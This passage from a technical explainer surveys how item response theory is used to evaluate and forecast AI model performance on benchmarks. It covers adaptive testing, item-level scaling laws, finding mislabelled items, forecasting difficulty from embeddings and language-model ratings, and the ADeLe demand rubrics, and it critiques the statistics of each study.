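The additional abilities explain only some of the success. When the researchers picked all the test items in advance, the ordinary two-parameter model did about as well as the multidimensional one until the budget reached 32 items. Within a single task, 16 items gave an error of 5.4 points with the two-parameter model and 5.5 with the multidimensional one. At 1,024 items, an ordinary regression trained separately for each target task had become more accurate than both. That comparison favours the regression somewhat, because it can be used only when the target tasks are known in advance.

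Items also differ greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average item about faulty tables from BIG-Bench Extra Hard is 60 times as expensive as an MMLU question about world religions. Choosing items by their information divided by their average number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) reduced the tokens needed to get below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the cheapest items worked much worse.

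### Using probabilities instead of passes and fails

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the computing power behind it. Most scaling laws directly predict the average score on a benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) instead treats ability as a function of computing power, uses IRT to forecast the result on each item, and averages those forecasts. The version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference describes two large studies.

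The first study covers 25 models from six families on 15 datasets, with up to 359 checkpoints (copies saved during training) per model. In part of the study, the researchers used item difficulties that earlier work had fitted to between 42 and 91 other language models, and gave each checkpoint an adaptive test of 100 questions. The resulting ability curve closely tracked accuracy on the full dataset and was less noisy than accuracy on 100 random questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of IRT, because the adaptive test also used difficulties estimated from many other models.

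Both ability and full accuracy still jumped suddenly during training, and the jumps were hard to predict from computing power. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer changed more smoothly, so the researchers replaced the usual pass-fail likelihood with one based on the beta distribution, which can handle results such as 0.37. They argue that this also makes it possible to estimate difficulty from fewer models, since a probability contains more information than a pass or fail.

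The second study asks how often a model will succeed if it has several attempts. It uses 15 models and 10 datasets, with up to 10,000 samples per question. If the chance on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The subject with a 23% chance of passing an item has a 73% chance of passing it at least once in five attempts. This holds only if 23% is the chance on each new attempt at that particular item. If the subject always passes 23% of such items and always fails the rest, five attempts are no better than one.

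### Are there two planning abilities?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses multidimensional IRT to test whether planning is a single ability. It evaluates language models on ACPBench-Hard, which has eight tasks of 130 items each. Some tasks concern the next step, such as listing the actions that are possible now, while others concern everything that could happen later, such as determining whether a fact can ever become true.

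The main comparison had 27 subjects: nine AI models, each answering directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with files to use as a scratchpad. The table gives results for five of the seven logistic models tested. AIC and BIC measure how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better in every column.

| Abilities | Type | Log loss on hidden results | AIC | BIC |
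|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | noncompensatory | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | noncompensatory | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | noncompensatory | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues prefer a model with two abilities, in which strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Operational reasoning is the ability to check actions and their immediate effects, and structural enumeration is the ability to work out what is reachable. Increasing model size and using step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration.

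They also tested this interpretation by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true. Its accuracy on items about reachable facts rose from 55% to 70%, and its estimated structural ability rose too, with no clear change in operational ability. However, accuracy hardly changed on the other two tasks that depend mainly on structural ability, so the result seems to come largely from one task.

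The evidence for more than one ability is reasonably good, because log loss on the hidden results was about 9% lower with the noncompensatory two-ability model than with the one-ability model. The evidence for exactly two is weaker. A four-ability model predicted the hidden results slightly better, and the BIC comparison depends on the sample size, since the penalty grows with it. The published BIC values correspond to a sample of nine, the number of AI models. With a sample of 27, the one-ability model would have a lower BIC than the two-ability model.

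The study also doesn't show that the abilities cannot compensate for one another. Its compensatory formula adds up a subject's abilities without giving items different loadings, so the total acts as a single ability, and the model was bound to perform about as well as the one-ability model. A fairer test would compare the noncompensatory model with a compensatory one whose loadings differ between items.

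### Finding faulty items

More able subjects pass a sound item more often, but if the answer key is wrong, the most able subjects may be marked wrong most often. Land and Bikel used this pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks, with results from 114 models on 20,986 items. They first removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and another 137 with a tied or invalid leading answer.

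They then estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted the four-parameter model to each remaining item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. An item is suspect if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better, because on that curve the chance of a pass falls as ability rises.

This flagged 874 items. One was a question about business etiquette in Japan, and its supposedly better reply included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. To check the flags on a large scale, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 review other models' arguments for and against each key. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as having no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding items with no single best answer, it classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious as mislabelled.

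These percentages may be unreliable, because GPT-5.4 may share the mistakes of the strong models whose disagreement with the answer key led to the flags. IRT's 95% was also only modestly better than the 91.5% from a much simpler method, which ranked the items by how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the key.

The method can also flag correctly labelled items. It flagged six from GPQA, whose answer keys experts had checked. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guessed on these questions while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Such items look the same as mislabelled ones in pass-fail data, so someone has to read them to tell which they are.

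### What can go wrong

IRT treats the subjects as independent test-takers, but AI models from one family share training data and methods and tend to fail the same items. Fifty related models provide less information than fifty unrelated ones, so the standard errors come out too small. Two models show this dependence when their results are more alike than their abilities can explain. Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more, and they still warn that the effective number of models is below 114. In WILD, 17 of the 65 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Even if all ten test models were Qwens, seven others would remain in the training set, so the random splits never test the method on Qwen as an unfamiliar family. Holding out whole families would show how much the forecasts depend on having related models in the training set.

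The parameters can also shift when the set of models changes. If stronger models join and the researcher resets the average ability to 0, all the old abilities and difficulties move down by the same amount, which is harmless. A change in the items' relative difficulty is a problem. Suppose long multiplication and an obscure historical fact were equally hard for older models. If newer models have a calculator, the multiplication becomes easy while the fact stays hard, and the old difficulties no longer give good forecasts. To detect this, a researcher can fit older and newer models separately and plot one set of difficulties against the other. In the one-parameter model, the points should lie close to a straight line, and items far from it have changed in relative difficulty.

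Another assumption is that, among subjects of equal ability, those who fail one item are no more likely to fail another. Items that share a cause of failure violate this assumption. A subject that misreads a passage may fail all ten questions about it, which is closer to one failure than to ten. If the ten questions amount to one, the true standard error is about three times the reported one. Researchers can detect the problem by looking for groups of items that subjects tend to fail together even after accounting for ability. WILD probably has this problem to some degree, because it includes 7,500 items from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of the same word problems by changing names and numbers. One remedy is the bifactor model, which adds a separate ability for each group of items alongside the general one.

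Finally, difficulty estimates are uncertain when there are few models, however many items there are. With 27 independent subjects of known ability, the standard error of an item's difficulty in the one-parameter model is at least 0.38. If each subject has a 5% chance of passing, it rises to 0.88, nearly as large as the usual spread of abilities. Huang and colleagues therefore don't claim precise difficulties for single items. When Land and Bikel repeated their audit with fewer models, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious items stayed near 97% with 57 models, but fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

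Warning signs include estimates at the limits the software allows, and difficulties that change a lot when the researcher refits the data with a random half of the models. Adaptive testing can make the problem worse because it tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, and in a small sample some of those estimates will be high only by luck.

### Items without any results

If no model has attempted an item, every possible difficulty fits the data equally well. A prior still produces an estimate, but the estimate is the same for every new item.

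If that estimate is 0, the subject with an ability of 0.80 gets a forecast of 69% on both a simple sum and an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AUROC among new items is 0.5. To do better, a forecaster has to use information about the items themselves, such as their text.

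## Forecasting success on items no model has attempted

If long chains of reasoning and specialist knowledge made past items hard, they will probably make a new item hard too. A forecaster can learn from past items how much each feature adds to difficulty, estimate the new item's difficulty from its features, and put that estimate into the usual IRT formula.

### The linear logistic test model

Fischer's linear logistic test model (LLTM) of 1973 is the simplest method of this kind. It keeps the one-parameter formula but makes the difficulty of item *j* a weighted sum of the item's features:

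$$b_j=w_0+w_1x_{j1}+w_2x_{j2}+\dots$$

Each *x* is the amount of one feature in the item, such as the number of reasoning steps, and each *w* is that feature's weight, which is the same for every item. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020), a paper on modelling how students learn, credits the LLTM with the idea that several mental operations can combine to make an item difficult.

Suppose the results on past items give a starting value of −1.5, a weight of 0.8 per reasoning step and a weight of 1.2 for specialist knowledge. A new item that takes three reasoning steps and requires specialist knowledge has a difficulty of −1.5 + 3 × 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.1. A subject model with an ability of 0.8 has a probability of passing it of σ(0.8 − 2.1), or 21%.

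The weights come from comparisons between past items. If four-step items tend to be 0.8 harder than three-step items that are otherwise alike, the weight per step is 0.8. This works only if the past items are varied enough. If every specialist item also has many steps, the results cannot show which feature makes those items hard. And if no past item has more than five steps, forecasting a twenty-step item means assuming that each further step adds the same difficulty.

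The LLTM also gives the same difficulty to any two items with the same features. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies the method to volunteers identifying animals in photographs, with one difficulty term for the camera site and another for the species. These terms measure how much a bad site or a similarity between two gazelle species adds to the difficulty, but not how hard a particular photograph is.

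To allow for this, *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) adds a residual, a random term for whatever the features miss. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1, the example item's difficulty is probably between 1.1 and 3.1. The chance of a pass is 43% at a difficulty of 1.1 and 9% at 3.1. Averaging over all possible difficulties raises the forecast from 21% to about 25%. Uncertainty about difficulty should pull a forecast towards 50%.

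The size of the residual depends on the features. The same paper cites a 1991 study by Scheuneman, Gerritz and Embretson of the reading section of an American examination for teachers. Sentence structure, subject matter and the thinking and knowledge required accounted for about 65% of the variance in item difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is about 0.6. The error on new items might be larger, since the 65% describes the fit to existing ones. Estimating an item's difficulty equally well without the features would take results from about a dozen well-matched test-takers.

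### Different weights for different models

The LLTM gives each subject a single ability, so it ranks the items in the same order for every subject and makes identical forecasts for two subjects of equal ability. Those forecasts will be poor if one subject reasons well but lacks specialist knowledge and the other has the knowledge but reasons poorly.

Explanatory item response models can relax this. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces them from Fischer's model to a general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004. Like the LLTM, they use known properties of the items to explain the item parameters. They can also let the weight of a feature differ between subjects:

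$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\theta_i-w_0-w_{i1}x_{j1}-w_{i2}x_{j2}-\dots\big).$$

In this example, both subjects have an ability of 0.8, and their weights average to those used above. Item X has four reasoning steps and requires no specialist knowledge, while item Y has one step and requires specialist knowledge.

| | LLTM, either subject | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
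| Weight for specialist knowledge | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of passing X | 29% | 67% | 8% |
| Chance of passing Y | 57% | 43% | 71% |

The LLTM forecasts that both subjects will do better on Y, which is wrong for subject A.

The drawback is that each subject now needs its own weight for every feature. Researchers can make this more manageable by assuming that the weights vary around a common average, so that a subject with few results gets weights close to that average. With hundreds of features, researchers usually have to reduce the features to a few dimensions first.

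Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory* that a single measure of ability does not fit language models. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 112 language models and allowed discrimination to be negative. Many items had a discrimination near or below zero, so more able models did no better on them. More accurate models also often failed items that less accurate models passed.

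When a stronger model fails items that a weaker one passes, this is only weak evidence for several abilities, because IRT only requires the abler model to have a higher chance of passing. Suppose one model has a 60% chance on every item, another has a 50% chance, and their results are independent. The better model will still fail about 40% of the items that the weaker one passes. Some of the negative discriminations may also come from wrong answer keys, which Land and Bikel detected using the same pattern. Showing that several abilities improve forecasts on held-out items is more convincing.

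### Skill tags

In educational testing, the features are often expert tags for the skills each item requires. A Q-matrix records these tags in a table with one row per item and one column per skill, where 1 means the item requires the skill and 0 means it does not. Unlike ADeLe's demand levels, a tag does not show how much of the skill an item requires, so an easy linear equation and a very hard one can have the same row.

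In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a Q-matrix of 35 mathematical skills. Of these, 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or graph theory, and 13 are thinking skills, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model proposed the skills and tagged the items. Experts reviewed all the skills and checked a random 10% of the tags.

The study tested 41 models, from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1. They attempted 748 mathematics items from MMLU, 1,351 from MMLU-Pro and the 500 in MATH500, which requires free-form answers instead of multiple choice. A neural-network version of multidimensional IRT estimated 35 abilities for each model. The network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success.

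Zhang and colleagues forecast a subject's result on a new item by comparing the subject's abilities with the item's difficulty, using only the skills in the item's tags. They give every new item a default difficulty of 0.5 for every skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of estimating it, and a default discrimination of 1. A subject therefore gets the same forecast on any two new items with the same tags, even if one is far harder.

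They tested this by hiding a random tenth of a benchmark's items, and by estimating abilities on one benchmark and forecasting results on another. They report average AUROCs above 0.81 within benchmarks and from 0.77 to 0.81 across them. The appendix gives slightly higher cross-benchmark figures, with averages over all 41 models from 0.79 to 0.84 and results for single models from 0.77 to 0.86.

These figures are surprisingly high for tags that don't rate difficulty, but the baselines are very weak. One forecasts the subject's overall accuracy for every item, and another uses IRT with one ability and the default difficulty. Both give constant forecasts, so their AUROC is 0.5. The third makes random forecasts. A more useful baseline would forecast the average pass rate of other models on items with the same tags. Without it, it is unclear how much of the success comes from the individual model's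 profile and how much from tags that mark topics that are hard for every model.

All six cross-benchmark pairs are also in mathematics. They show that abilities estimated on one set of mathematics problems can help forecast results on another set with a different mix of topics and sometimes a different answer format, but not that the method works on an unfamiliar kind of task. Zhang and colleagues extended it to physics, chemistry and computer science, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, but they made a new list of skills for each subject and tested it on other items from the same part of MMLU-Pro.

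Even within mathematics, two of the six pairs are questionable because MMLU and MMLU-Pro share many questions, and Zhang and colleagues do not report checking for the overlap. The two pairs that combine these benchmarks have the highest average AUROCs, at 0.84 each, while the four that involve MATH500 average between 0.79 and 0.83. Shared questions might explain the difference, although the two benchmarks are also similar in other ways.

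The skill names are easy to overinterpret. None of the 2,599 items has the tag for accurate calculation, which is hard to believe of three mathematics benchmarks, while 62% have the tag "synthesis and evaluation". Zhang and colleagues also estimated the abilities separately from each benchmark and found that the models ranked fairly consistently. For 14 of the 19 skills with enough items, the correlation was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. But the rankings would also agree if the models differed only in general mathematical ability, since the strongest models would then rank near the top for every skill.

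### Text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. A researcher can therefore fit a regression that predicts an item's difficulty from its embedding, without having to list skills or tag items.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, combined embeddings with several abilities per subject. Their forecast is

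$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\alpha_i+u_{i1}v_{j1}+u_{i2}v_{j2}+\dots\big),$$

where α is the subject's general level, each *u* is one of its abilities, and each *v* is a property of the item. They first estimated all of these from the response matrix, then trained a small neural network to compute the item properties from the embedding. For a new item, only the embedding is necessary. This is a compromise between giving every subject the same weights and giving each one a separate weight for every number in the embedding.

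The data came from 11 datasets in HELM, a public collection of language-model results, each with 436 to 29,407 questions. The researchers held out a fifth of the questions at a time, and also used the parameters from one dataset to forecast results on another. They calculated AUROC for each question, to measure how well the forecasts ranked the models, and for each model, to measure how well they ranked the questions.

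Their method consistently ranked models on a question better than both the models' average accuracy and a method that predicts a one-parameter difficulty from the embedding. Those two baselines rank the models in the same order on every question, so beating them is better evidence for multiple abilities than the failures of stronger models are. A regression with separate weights for each model did better than their method on some datasets and worse on others.

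When Shang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, they could sometimes still rank the models. This is not very surprising, since a generally strong model is likely to do well elsewhere too. Ranking the questions for a single model mostly failed, with AUROCs close to 0.5. They report the 90th percentile across models instead of the average, which makes the method look better. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore means that for nine models in ten, the forecasts were about as good as chance or worse.

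Yao and colleagues place both models and questions in one space, as arrows from a common origin. The direction of a question's arrow represents what the question is about, and its length represents how hard it is. With *M* as the model's arrow and *Q* as the question's, the chance of a pass is

$$p=\sigma\left(\frac{M\cdot Q}{\lVert Q\rVert}-\lVert Q\rVert\right).$$

The fraction is the model's ability in the direction of the question. Suppose a model's arrow extends 2 units in the direction of mathematics and −0.5 units in the direction of law. On a question of length 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly if the question is about mathematics and an 18% chance if it is about law.

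They trained this on the results of 112 models on ten benchmarks. Its pass-or-fail forecasts were right for 75% of the held-out results from familiar benchmarks, more than for an earlier embedding method. They then left out one benchmark at a time, which reduced the overall accuracy to 63%. The loss varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of forecasts, benchmark in training | Accuracy of forecasts, benchmark left out |
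|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68.4% | 46.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 80.0% | 26.7% |

Only 27% of the forecasts for PIQA were correct, so reversing every forecast would have done better. The method seems to have badly misjudged how difficult the benchmark was overall. It may still have ranked the items sensibly, but accuracy does not measure ranking.

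High accuracy can be misleading too. The models passed only about 3% of the items from ASDiv, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, so forecasting failure every time would be right 97% of the time. The trained method did no better than that. (Such a low pass rate on easy problems suggests that the grader rejected many correct answers.)

Yao and colleagues tried to anticipate which benchmarks would lose the most accuracy by comparing the average direction of each benchmark's questions with that of all the others. Benchmarks with an unusual average direction, such as PIQA and GSM8K, tended to lose more. But MMLU's average direction was similar to the rest, and it still lost 22 points, perhaps because one average cannot represent so many subjects. The directions are also hard to interpret. When they sorted the MMLU questions into 57 groups by direction, the groups matched the 57 official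 subjects only moderately well.

### Features rated by a language model

The features can also be ratings from a language model, as in ADeLe. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, compared such ratings with embeddings on coding tasks. Their subjects are agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions. Forecasts are especially valuable here because running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, costs $350 to $500 on average.

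Claude Opus 4.6 read the description of each problem, the tests that check the answer and a reference solution. It then rated properties such as the complexity of the change and how easy it is to verify. A second agent, running GPT-5.4, explored and rated the code repository. This produced 28 features in total, and most experiments used 15 of them. An embedding of the problem and its solution was also computed for comparison.

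The rest of the method is close to the LLTM. Ge and colleagues fitted a one-parameter IRT model to past results, then used linear regression to predict the item difficulties from the features. They tested it on randomly held-out items from four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.84 with the ratings, 0.82 with the embedding and 0.72 for a baseline that forecasts each agent's average success rate. They also held out two whole benchmarks in turn, SWE-bench Pro and GSO (in which agents have to make programs run faster), and trained on the other three.

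| AUROC of forecasts based on | SWE-bench Pro, random items held out | SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark held out | GSO, random items held out | GSO, whole benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.656 | 0.571 | 0.718 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.752 | 0.667 | 0.756 | 0.724 |
| Language-model ratings | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Both | 0.763 | 0.674 | 0.787 | 0.719 |

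The baseline is above 0.5 because these figures pool the results of all the agents. A forecast gets credit for giving strong agents a higher chance of success than weak ones, even if it can't tell easy items from hard ones. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who calculated the AUROC for one model at a time.

On randomly held-out items, combining the ratings with the embedding usually worked slightly better than using either alone. When a whole benchmark was new, the ratings alone did better than the combination, which suggests that the regression had learned patterns in the embeddings specific to the training benchmarks. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two test benchmarks. The ratings also had a small advantage, because Ge and colleagues had chosen the 15 ratings for their usefulness on all four benchmarks, including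 the two they later held out.

An IRT model that had seen the held-out results reached 0.91 on both benchmarks. A real forecast could not use those results, but the gap suggests that the features leave out much of what makes coding tasks hard. Ge and colleagues describe their difficulty predictions for an entirely new benchmark as a coarse first estimate.

The ratings also depend on information that is not always available. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the problem description alone had an AUROC of 0.786. Adding the repository raised it to 0.797, the tests to 0.833, and the reference solution to 0.845. On GSO, the solution alone raised it from 0.728 to 0.774. A benchmark designer usually has tests and a solution, but a company with a real bug to fix does not, so it should expect the lower figures.

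The choice of rater can also matter. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 for most of the ratings made little difference on the two SWE-bench sets, but the AUROC of the combined features on GSO fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

### Separating the language model from its scaffold

An agent's success depends on its scaffold as well as its language model. Ge and colleagues therefore give each of them an ability and add the two together:

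$$p=\sigma(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-b).$$

If a language model has an ability of 1.2 and its scaffold has an ability of 0.3, the agent has a 35% chance of passing an item of difficulty 2.1. With a scaffold of ability 0.9, the chance rises to 50%.

This makes it possible to combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, because the same language models and scaffolds often appear in different combinations. It also allows forecasts for new combinations of model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 when each item's average pass rate was used as the forecast. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.923 and 0.839. These AUROCs are much higher than those for new benchmarks because other agents had already attempted the items.

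The predicted ability is also a good starting point for adaptive testing. In a test with 30 new combinations, it took about ten randomly chosen items to match the accuracy the prediction had before the agent attempted anything. After about 40 items, the starting point no longer made much difference.

It is less certain that the abilities of the language model and the scaffold add up. Replacing their sum with either the larger or the smaller of the two lowered the AUROC on held-out results only from 0.939 to 0.937, so there is little evidence for preferring the sum. The sum also leaves out any special fit between a language model and a scaffold, which Ge and colleagues warn may become a problem as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. If a language model appears only with its own scaffold, and no other language model uses that scaffold, it is impossible to tell from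 the results how much each contributes.

### Choosing features

| Features | Cost | Readability | Transfer to new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tags | Experts design a list of skills for each subject, and a person or language model tags every item | High, if the tags are accurate | Good between mathematics benchmarks, with no test on other kinds of task |
| Text embeddings | Very low per item, but the regression needs results on many past items | Very low | Unreliable, and often poor when the new benchmark is unlike the old ones |
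| Language-model ratings | Someone writes a rubric, and a strong model reads every item and sometimes explores a repository | High, if the ratings are accurate | Slightly better than embeddings on coding benchmarks, but much worse than on new items from a familiar benchmark |

Embeddings suit adding items to an existing benchmark, since they cost almost nothing and work fairly well there. For a new benchmark, ratings or tags also have the advantage that a person can check them. If the forecasts are poor, the researcher can look for a demand missing from the list, whereas the cause is hard to find with embeddings.

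None of these features guarantees accurate probabilities on a new benchmark. The four studies rely mainly on AUROC or accuracy, which don't measure calibration. If a new benchmark is one logit harder than its features suggest, perhaps because the grader is strict, the forecasts may still rank the items perfectly, but the model will solve only 27% of the items forecast at 50%.

A few results can correct an error of this kind, because the researcher only has to estimate the shift in difficulty for the whole benchmark. If a subject of known ability attempts 100 of the new items and passes about half, the standard error of the shift is roughly 0.2. The researcher can then use the features to estimate how the items differ in difficulty. Any test of the forecasts should leave out those 100 items.

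## Rating what a task demands

The coding study rated features such as the complexity of a code change, so its ratings don't apply to a history question. ADeLe's 18 rubrics, each rating one demand from 0 to 5+, are meant to work for any task posed in text.

### The dimensions

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
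| Knowledge (5) | natural sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics; applied sciences, such as medicine and law; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other demands (2) | atypicality; volume |
| Percentage scale (1) | unguessability |

"Mind modelling" means working out what other people believe, want or feel, and "calibrating knowns and unknowns" means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues took the cognitive dimensions from an earlier taxonomy of 14 capabilities, which draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Tolan and colleagues wrote rubrics for that taxonomy in 2021, but these recorded only whether a task required each capability. Zhou and colleagues dropped the capabilities that don't apply to text, such as auditory processing, split some others and added levels. They also added the knowledge dimensions, because general capabilities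 alone would not explain results in science or the humanities.

Atypicality, volume and unguessability affect the pass rate without changing the thinking an item requires. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. A model may pass a familiar item from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is.

Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to finish the task. An exercise of ten easy sums requires no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum. But a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that benchmark designers often make items harder by adding volume.

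Unguessability is the percentage of guesses that would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options. A model that knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and guesses the rest will score 55% if each question has four options and 46% if each has ten. This dimension needs no rubric because, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website, a program calculates it from the number of options.

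Without these three dimensions, a forecaster could easily attribute a model's failures to the wrong demand. If the mathematics items in a collection are also the longest, a model that makes errors because items are long will seem bad at mathematics.

### From rubric to rating

Each rubric starts with a description of the demand. For logical reasoning, the demand is the need to "match and apply rules, procedures, algorithms or systematic steps to premises". The rubric then describes six levels, which Zhou and colleagues call none, very low, low, intermediate, high and very high, and gives three example items for each. In the knowledge rubrics, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

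GPT-4o rated one item on one rubric at a time, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number. The 16,108 items and 18 rubrics required 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to apply one rubric to 50 items, so one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole collection.

In one item printed in the supplement, Miranda enlarges a picture that is 4 cm wide and 6 cm long until it is 10 cm wide, and the task is to find its new length. Zhou and colleagues list knowledge of formal sciences as the item's highest demand, and both GPT-4o and the human raters put that at level 2. This fits the middle-school description of that level, since the item only requires knowing how proportions work. None of the other 17 ratings is above 2. The question has ten options, so its unguessability is 90%. GPT-4o answered it correctly, as expected of a model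 whose abilities are well above 2.

### What a level is supposed to mean

The levels also have a numerical definition, which is meant to make a 4 in logical reasoning comparable with a 4 in knowledge of law. An item is at level *l* if a group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people has at least a 95% chance of containing someone who answers it correctly, and no lower level meets this condition. (Zhou and colleagues define *l* as the highest such number in the preprint, but any larger group also meets the condition, so they must mean the lowest.)

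If each person independently has a chance *p* of answering correctly, the definition requires

$$1-(1-p)^{10^l}\ge 0.95.$$

When *p* is small, the chance that everyone fails is close to $e^{-p\,10^l}$. This has to be at most 0.05, so

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^l}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{10^l}.$$

The approximation is slightly off at level 1, where the exact figure is 26% instead of 30%. The levels then correspond to these pass rates:

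| Level | Size of group | Share of people who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | less than 0.03% |

The preprint is inconsistent about this. It also says that roughly one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*, and it treats a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly as level 1, which implies one in 10<sup>*l*</sup>. At level 3, these two versions give 1% and 0.1%, a tenfold difference equal to one whole level, and the earlier version gives 0.3%.

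A more basic difficulty is that an item has 18 levels but only one pass rate. The definition presumably refers to the share of people who would pass if this demand were the only thing that could make them fail, and nobody can observe that directly.

GPT-4o's ratings probably don't meet such an exact definition, because GPT-4o is prompted to choose the description that fits, not to estimate how many people would pass. The published examples also suggest that they don't. The preprint gives the Sally-Anne task as a possible example of level 4 for social cognition. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Level 4 would mean that at most three people in a thousand can answer, but most children can by about the age of five.

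The supplement gives another example, a four-option question about a celebrity facing rumours. If she stays silent, the public will believe them, but if she denies them, they will spread further. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated the question's social demand at 5. That rating implies that fewer than three people in 10,000 could answer it, although a quarter would get it right by guessing.

Researchers can feasibly test the definition directly only at the lower levels. With 300 people, they could tell level 1 from level 2, but they would need 10,000 people to expect even three correct answers to an item at the bottom of level 4. Zhou and colleagues call the definition a rule of thumb, and the checks they describe compare ratings with other ratings. It is safer to read the levels as an ordering from easier to harder.

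Zhou and colleagues intend the scales to be ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice the demand of level 2, so the levels must be correctly spaced. A trained predictor doesn't need correct spacing, because it can learn from a subject model's results how much the pass rate drops between any two levels. But an ability score of 4.5 is hard to interpret in human terms if the levels have no reliable connection to human pass rates.

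### How well the raters agree

Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each of the 18 rubrics, with at least three items at every level. Five team members did the rating, and three of them rated each item independently before meeting to reach a consensus. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating.

To measure agreement they used an index called *r*<sub>WG</sub>. Its usual formula for one item is

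$$r_{WG}=1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings and σ² is the variance to expect if raters picked levels at random. With six levels, σ² is 35/12, or about 2.9. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 give an index of 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. By convention, an average above 0.7 counts as good agreement.

Before their discussion, the human raters averaged 0.83, with a low of 0.70 for social sciences and humanities. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. (The preprint calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation in one place and *r*<sub>WG</sub> in others. The supplement to the *Nature* paper uses *r*<sub>WG</sub>.)

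These numbers are less impressive than they look, because two raters who differed by exactly one level on *every* item would still have an index of 0.83. GPT-4o would get an index of 0.86 if it were one level away from the consensus on about four items in five and matched it on the rest. In practice, it matched the consensus more often than that but also made some larger errors. The charts in the supplement show 13 items that the human raters put at level 3 for everyday knowledge. GPT-4o put six of them at 3 and spread the other seven across all the remaining levels, from 0 to 5.

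Easy cases also raise the average. A question about contract law, for example, clearly requires no chemistry. For knowledge of natural sciences, both the consensus and GPT-4o gave 23 of the 50 items a rating of 0.

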